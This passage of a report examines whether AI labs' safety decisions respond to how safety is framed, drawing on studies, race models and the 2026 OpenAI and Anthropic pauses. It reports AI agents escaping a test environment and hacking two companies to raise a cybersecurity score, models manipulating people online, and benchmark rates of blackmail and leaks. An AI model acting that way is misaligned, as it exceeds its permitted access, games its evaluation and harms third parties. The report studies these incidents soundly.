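The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also improves when the model gets more answers right. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. A company that had only trained a bigger model could report its Brier score and say that calibration had improved.

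When a property is highly correlated with capability, companies will probably improve it anyway as they make models more capable. The property may still be important, but nobody needs to argue for it on safety grounds. The properties in the lower half of the table need a separate effort. Some of that effort may still be profitable, since a bank might well pay more for a model that resists jailbreaks.

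The models in that study are long out of date, and later measurements show weaker relationships. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' capability with how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding 19 more models brought the correlation to −0.16, though the data are too noisy to rule out the original figure. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among the original 21 models and 0.34 in the larger set. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models and its own measure of safe behaviour.

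Correlations across a few dozen models are sensitive to which models are included. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02. The newer results don't show that capability makes models less safe, but they give a company no reason to expect that making models more capable will also make them behave safely.

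A model's developer seemed to matter more. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leak rankings and more than half in the jailbreak rankings. The study can't show what the developers did differently, but their choices apparently matter even among equally capable models.

### Business reasons and moral reasons at work

Employees who want their company to address social issues tend to emphasize the economic side of those issues and play down the moral side, according to research by Scott Sonenshein described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007). They do this especially with people who rank above them or care less about social responsibility.

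Justifying safety by its benefits may be a mistake. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three workplace surveys and one experiment with written scenarios, on issues such as protecting the environment and reducing poverty. Moral language influenced managers more than economic language did, especially when employees tied it to the company's values or mission. It seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, rather than by inspiring them to help others. Slides on an early version of the research (Ethical Systems, 2016) report that the business case had no effect across five studies.

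Sonenshein's finding exposes a weakness in the surveys. If employees save economic arguments for unsympathetic bosses, those arguments will fail more often even if they are the best available. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants didn't have to spend real money.

The condition about values is encouraging for AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so an engineer at any of them can appeal to that purpose. But supporting a social cause usually costs a company much less than holding back its main product, and managers may find guilt easier to accept than the loss of a quarter's revenue.

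A second line of research examines how companies justify their commitment to diversity. In *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2023) first classified the statements of Fortune 500 companies. According to an interview with them in Time, close to 80% made a business case, for example that diverse teams perform better, and only 1% or 2% called diversity a matter of fairness.

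In five experiments, people then read a company's statement and said how much they would feel they belonged there. The participants included 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, several hundred women in science and technology, and 480 African American students. Those who read the business case expected to belong less than those who read the fairness case, and this made them less interested in joining. The business case made them worry that colleagues would judge them by stereotypes. Compared with a statement that gave no justification, the fairness case also lowered expected belonging, but by about half as much as the business case did.

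The analogy between diversity and safety is loose. Job seekers who read a business case for diversity are told that the company values them for what their group can contribute. A business case for safety treats users and the public, rather than job seekers, as means to a profit, so engineers who read it have no reason to feel stereotyped. They could still infer that the company's commitment will last only as long as it is profitable, and those who care most about safety might then go elsewhere, but no known experiment has tested this.

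The statement that gave no justification was effective. Like the password studies, this result supports writing a safety test into the launch requirements without arguing about whether the test is worthwhile.

### Safer, and therefore faster

Some arguments for the benefits of safety work present it as a way to move faster. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide that urges capabilities researchers to take up alignment work, lists as one benefit that they may find this work "can enable the launch of products". A team that accepts this argument may use the added safety to move faster, which researchers call risk compensation.

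Suppose that each release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and that a team makes five releases a year. New safeguards halve the risk, and the team responds by releasing twice as often:

before: 5 · 0.02 = 0.10 harmful releases a year

after: 10 · 0.01 = 0.10 harmful releases a year

The company has twice as many products and the public is no safer. But compensation may cancel only part of the benefit. If the team made seven releases instead of ten, the figure would be 0.07, and the public would keep 60% of the reduction it would have had with five releases.

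The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall because drivers took more risks. The best-known evidence for it comes from a taxi fleet in Munich in the 1980s, where some cars had anti-lock brakes and others didn't. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as the other drivers.

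Other safeguards show little or no such effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, and they found no significant sign that drivers became more dangerous to others. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found clear support for risk compensation in only two, both from the same laboratory.

In 2000, James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, offered a way to reconcile such results. He proposed that people are more likely to compensate for a safeguard when they notice it, when it affects how they can act, when they have a motive to take more risk and when nobody stops them. A taxi driver notices better brakes and earns more by driving faster, but a seat belt doesn't help anyone arrive sooner. By this reasoning, "these safeguards let us ship faster" is a poor choice of words because it draws attention to the safeguards and gives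 engineers a motive to take more risk. But none of these studies varied the description of a safeguard, so the effect of the wording is a guess.

A company can limit risk compensation by capping total risk per year instead of risk per release. With a cap of 0.05 expected harmful releases a year, the team in the example could make five releases with the new safeguards, and the public would get the full benefit.

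### When the benefit argument is the better one

If decision-makers give no weight to harming other people (w = 0), a moral argument can't change the outcome. They will still adopt whatever is profitable, as developers did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Justifying safety by its benefits does no damage there, because the company would never have held back a model for moral reasons. The selection argument applies to companies where people care about such harm and might learn to care less.

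Making a safety measure cheaper also helps when people care only a little. In the example of the withheld model, a cost of $5 million required a w above 0.25. If research cut the cost to $500,000, a w above 0.025 would be enough. The training documents that Tice and colleagues tested are attractive for a similar reason. They sharply reduced misaligned choices and lowered general ability by only a few points, a loss that a company could accept without being especially conscientious.

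Arguing from benefits may also be the only way an engineer can get a meeting. Employees who talk about money to a sceptical superior may know what persuades that person better than anyone could infer from survey averages. An engineer with a reputation for moralising may find it harder to be heard the next time.

### Giving both reasons

Research on energy use suggests that saying a test both protects people and saves time may not work as well as it should. In *Advertising energy saving programs*, Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) varied whether advertisements emphasised lower bills, environmental benefits or both. Emphasising money made people less willing to enrol. They also gave less attention to the environment when explaining their choice, even if the advertisement had emphasised both reasons. Their attention to money was about the same whichever advertisement they had read.

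This is the closest thing to direct evidence that talking about benefits lowers w. Money may also be a poor motive for keeping up a habit. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Energy Conservation* describes a study of 118 Los Angeles households in which messages about saving money lost their effect over time, while messages about harmful pollution did more to sustain energy saving. But the stakes are much lower in saving electricity at home than in releasing a model, and householders don't answer to investors.

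People who save energy already know that it lowers their bills, so an advertiser can leave out the money. Engineers may not know that a test saves time on average, so a lead who has the figures should share them. It is probably safest to put them in the schedule estimate and give the harm to users as the reason for the test. A lead who wants to mention both together should put the harm first and add that the team would run the test even if it saved no time: "We run this test because the flaw it checks for could hurt people. It usually saves us time as well, but we'd run it if it didn't."

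That last clause is a promise, and colleagues will notice if the company breaks it. Before a project starts, a lead could ask management which measures it would take at a loss, and how large a loss it would accept. If management would take none, the lead should leave the clause out.

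## What has driven release and training decisions at AI companies

Anthropic once committed to pausing development unilaterally under certain conditions, accepting a loss for the sake of safety, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026. Later that year OpenAI paused part of its training twice, the first time while Anthropic was saying that it had no need to. These cases involve the kinds of people and decisions this report is about, but rivals, accidents and company rules were influencing those people alongside any effect of framing.

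### Rivals as the reference point

In the earlier examples, a team measured gains and losses from its planned release date. A company is more likely to measure them from a performance target. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded from studies of executives that managers respond much less to probability estimates than to whichever critical target they are focused on. An executive may therefore give more weight to a competitor's upcoming launch than to a one-in-three chance of a serious flaw.

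The behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963, holds that companies set such targets by looking at their own past results or at other companies. Philip Bromiley (1991) and others noted that this theory and prospect theory both predict that companies below their target take more risks than companies above it. A lab whose new model beats its last one but trails a competitor's has met one target and missed the other. If its managers look mainly at the competitor, they see a loss, and both theories predict that they will be more willing to cut tests.

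Most managers seem to take risks when they are below target, provided that a loss would not ruin them. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* reports the choices of 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When no loss could ruin them, 71% took the risk. When researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64% of them switched to avoiding risk.

The evidence from companies' actual decisions is thinner. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies in which performance below target affected how much risk companies took. Companies took more risk in four of them and less in two. Audia and Greve suspected that managers watch either the target or the point at which the company would fail, whichever is closer. They tested this with data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, treating factory expansion as the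 risky decision. As performance fell further below target, small shipbuilders took fewer risks, while large ones took as many or more.

The leading AI companies look more like the large shipbuilders. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Companies that large could survive a failed release, so one that fell behind would be free to take more risks. This no longer holds if its executives think a dangerous model could ruin both the company and everyone else.

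Building a factory is also a different kind of risk from skipping a test. Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, argue that low-performing companies look for quick solutions to immediate problems, which makes them more inclined to take deviant risks. Their example is bribery, which they contrast with spending on research. Skipping a safety test isn't a crime in most places, but it is more like bribery than research because it is a quick way to avoid a delay.

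### A prisoner's dilemma without any bias

Competition could also make unbiased companies cut safety work, without any influence from wording or a feeling of loss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* argues that everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

Whether the labs really face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that two labs can each race or hold back. The first to build a very advanced system gains 100, unless the system causes a catastrophe that costs each lab 1,000. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. If neither does, nothing changes. With q as the chance of catastrophe, the average payoffs to one lab are:

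- Race while the rival holds back: (1 − q) · 100 − q · 1,000
- Race while the rival races: ½ · (1 − q) · 100 − q · 1,000
- Hold back while the rival races: −q · 1,000

| | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the rival holds back | 45 | −10 |
| Both race | −2.5 | −55 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −50 | −100 |

At 5%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. At 10%, each lab does best by copying the other, so two labs that trusted each other could both hold back, and neither would have a reason to start racing.

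This example combines two results from more elaborate models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarizes RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* as finding that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan studies a race that is already under way. A lab whose rival is racing will suffer any catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the 1,000 appears on both sides of its comparison and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse then doesn't deter the lab from racing.

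The cancellation depends on an assumption that needs me­thodical checking: that a second racer adds nothing to the danger.

If a second lab in the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%, racing would be worth −107.5 and holding back −100, so a lab would do better to hold back even if its rival were reckless. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. Nobody can measure that chance, and an unbiased lab's best choice may depend on it. A description that changes the estimate could therefore change the decision without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

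*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago, is often used as evidence that competition makes AI companies less careful. It studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

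The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by three economists and political scientists, who didn't observe any AI companies. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) also uses a model, and concludes that rational developers can be very reckless even if they fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. Both models show that developers can cut corners without being biased, but they don't rule out bias at AI companies.

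### Observations that would separate the explanations

A lab that takes more risks when it falls behind fits both explanations. Its managers may feel the gap as a loss, or they may have calculated that only a risky shortcut can still win. Other observations would be more informative:

| Situation | If rivals are the reference point | If labs are unbiased competitors |
|---|---|---|
| A lab is narrowly ahead | It is more careful than a lab narrowly behind | It hurries about as much, since a small delay could cost it the lead |
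| A lab misses its own deadline with no rival close | It may still cut tests, because the deadline is also a reference point | It keeps any test that is worth the time |
| Someone describes the same schedule as weeks lost or weeks recovered | Its choices change | Its choices stay the same |
| All labs slow down and can check on one another | A lab that is behind still feels pressure to catch up | Each lab can afford to slow down |

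The last row is the weakest test of the two explanations, because an unbiased lab may also reject an agreement that keeps it in second place. Both explanations can also be true. A lab could face a real prisoner's dilemma and also mind being second more than the money justifies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It analysed the choices of 338 people, each playing a company in a race against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the company in front at the end won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60%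 or 90% depending on the group.

Both of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their taste for gambling didn't predict their choices. The two researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the companies were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8:

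e^0.607 = 1.83

Being ahead or behind mattered less than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by 26%. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out each person's first choice. Among people who had just chosen unsafely while their rival chose safely, those further ahead were estimated to make slightly more unsafe choices.

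This weakly favours the explanation based on rivals' behaviour over the one based on being behind. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show the effect of competition itself. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company that skips a test puts other people at risk.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) adds that the company promised not to do so lightly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

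This resembles a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's model of the race, in which a player begins safely and then copies the other player. If every lab followed it, none would cut safeguards first, but one unsafe release could lead every lab to loosen them. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than a careless rival, which limits how far it would follow one.

Anthropic has described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company that is both competitive and careful puts pressure on others to match its standards. This presents safety as a benefit, but one that depends on the company staying competitive. Anthropic later used the same concern for influence to justify weakening one of its standards. When it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it argued that restraint by one company would leave the field to less responsible developers.

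In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less reason to hurry. A company that withdraws its commitment would give up that influence, a drawback this argument leaves out. But a promise influences rivals only if they believe it, and they may never have believed that Anthropic would stop while they carried on.

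In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 names came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

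The petition asks for rules that would bind everyone, as one would expect from people who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they are in one, because signing requires little of an employee and blaming competition also gives the company an excuse to continue. As Bueno de Mesquita points out in the university's article, companies can also have selfish reasons to want common rules, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

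Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has presented a slowdown as a gain. He told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and later spoke of giving society enough time to harden itself against new capabilities. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that several chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention. That month OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and backed four California bills.

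Amodei's long autumn essay on pacing put more weight on sacrifices. It lists those that Anthropic had made for safety, according to 凤凰网's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two chief executives wanted much the same thing but framed it in opposite ways, which suggests that the frame depends on what a speaker wants to emphasise and is weak evidence of how much risk the company will take.

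### Staying ahead as a safety measure

The most detailed account of how competition changed the meaning of safety inside a lab is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team before leaving in 2026. Zarkesh argues that the company's good intentions made compromises easier to justify. People who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.

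By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that might make the company fall behind. The letter's examples of safety policies that Anthropic gave up because of competition are its pause commitment and its decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a company doesn't store customers' data.

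The belief that staying ahead is safer could be correct, and it is possible to write down when. Let g be how much racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if that lab is first, and b the chance if a rival is. Finally, let r be the extra risk that a faster race creates whoever wins. Racing makes the world safer if:

g · (b − a) > r

Suppose racing raises a lab's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the lab wins and 20% if a rival does. Racing then removes 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points of risk, so it makes catastrophe less likely overall only if the faster race adds less than that. If the lab comes to think better of its rivals and lowers their figure to 12%, racing removes only 0.4 points, and the lab loses most of its safety case for racing.

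Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting others because it uses that distrust to justify its speed. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei's essay ran to about 4,000 words and gave that step one sentence. That sentence was praise, however, so its brevity is poor evidence of hostility toward OpenAI.

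"If we slow down, a less careful company will win" is a safety warning in a loss frame, but it makes slowing down sound more dangerous than speeding up. A manager therefore can't assume that engineers who worry more about catastrophe will want to wait. They may work faster, especially if they trust their own company much more than its rivals.

Zarkesh is one former employee, and people who leave a company over its direction are likely to judge it more harshly than those who stay. But Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices in the letter, and admits to having underestimated the strength of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a simpler explanation: competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This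 is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it doesn't depend on companies believing in their own virtue.

### What came before each slowdown

OpenAI first paused training after an accident. On 21 July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

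A rule also played a part in OpenAI's two-week pause. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it cited the breach and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so the rule existed years before any model to which it might apply.

Arguments for slowing down had been around for even longer, and more than a thousand employees had just signed a petition, but Altman gave the breach as his reason. This fits the earlier finding that people respond more to harm they have experienced than to odds they have read about. It also suggests that a lead who spent the spring rewording the case for a pause would have had less effect than the July breach.

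The pause had costs for OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI promised not to charge customers for it. OpenAI had still released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September.

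Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending humanity, will not slow the race because the prize for winning stays the same. The August pause shows that an accident can stop some training at one company for two weeks. The release a few weeks later shows that such a pause can have little effect on the race as a whole. The petition's claim that nobody can slow down alone is therefore too strong for short pauses, but it may be right for long ones.

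The second pause also began with an incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. Although this was a much smaller event than the hacking of two companies, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The rules introduced in August may explain this response, because they tell staff to pause a run unless they can quickly show that an alert is false. The monitoring tools are meant to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

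On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The company called them an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In October it announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it also required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

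At OpenAI, incidents led to pauses, which in turn led to rules. The rules may matter more than the pauses in the long run because they leave less to argue about before a launch. But OpenAI can change its own rules, as it did in 2025 when it made its requirements depend partly on its rivals.

Anthropic's most cautious recent decision is harder to explain. Axios reported that in August the company responded to OpenAI's pause by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By late November, according to Zarkesh, Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, brought in external evaluators and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work.

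In between, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, including models that manipulated people on the internet. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic for three years, resigned in alarm. OpenAI had also paused a second time, which under the Chicago model would be a reason for its rivals to slow down. Zarkesh doesn't say which of these mattered most to Anthropic, so the delay could be a response to an incident, an argument or a competitor's example.

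### What people inside the companies think

Some people who have built these models have serious doubts about the work. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, shares Coxon's belief that AI companies are on course to impose an unprecedented risk on society. Benton planned to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills that they continually discuss internally whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys".

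All three have left their companies, so their accounts are a poor guide to how many current employees share their doubts. If many do, a more alarming description of the risks would probably have little effect, as with the coal miners who already expected to lose their hearing. The obstacle would be that people with doubts lack the authority to stop a release, or that those with the authority fear a competitor more than the risks. Mills cites an estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they need to earn that money back.

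Direct research on how practitioners respond to arguments about safety is scarce and mostly old. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate writings on AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by other machine learning researchers over more philosophical ones. The writings also differed in topic, author and length, so the ratings can't show whether framing an argument around gains or losses matters. The ratings do suggest that a lead should consider whether an argument is technically credible before considering its frame.

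Interviews suggest that the way companies are organised and measure success affects how safety work is seen. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. The interviewees struggled to get priority for their work at companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical goals in the metrics their companies used to judge success. This evidence suggests that safety work looks like a loss partly because companies record the delays it causes, such as six weeks added to a schedule, but not the harms it prevents, which are harder to record. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 has asked practitioners how the description of safety work affects their decisions about training or release.

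### Why these histories can't isolate framing

The August pause can't show the effect of framing, because we don't know what the company would have done if someone had described the same facts differently. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had a serious breach, a model near its highest risk level and a petition signed by many of its own staff. Any of these could have led to a pause under almost any wording.

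Companies also often choose their words after they have made a decision. A company that has decided to pause will talk about the benefits of caution, and one that has decided to continue will talk about the danger of falling behind. The frame would then match the decision even if it had no influence on it.

Companies also write public statements for regulators, investors and customers. The wording that might sway an engineer is in memos, launch reviews and conversations that outsiders rarely see. If an executive had said "we can't lose two weeks" in a July meeting, the announcement of 18 August would not have shown it. These histories show no effect of framing, but that is only weak evidence that there was none. They do show that any effect was small enough that a breach, a threshold or a rival could have masked it.
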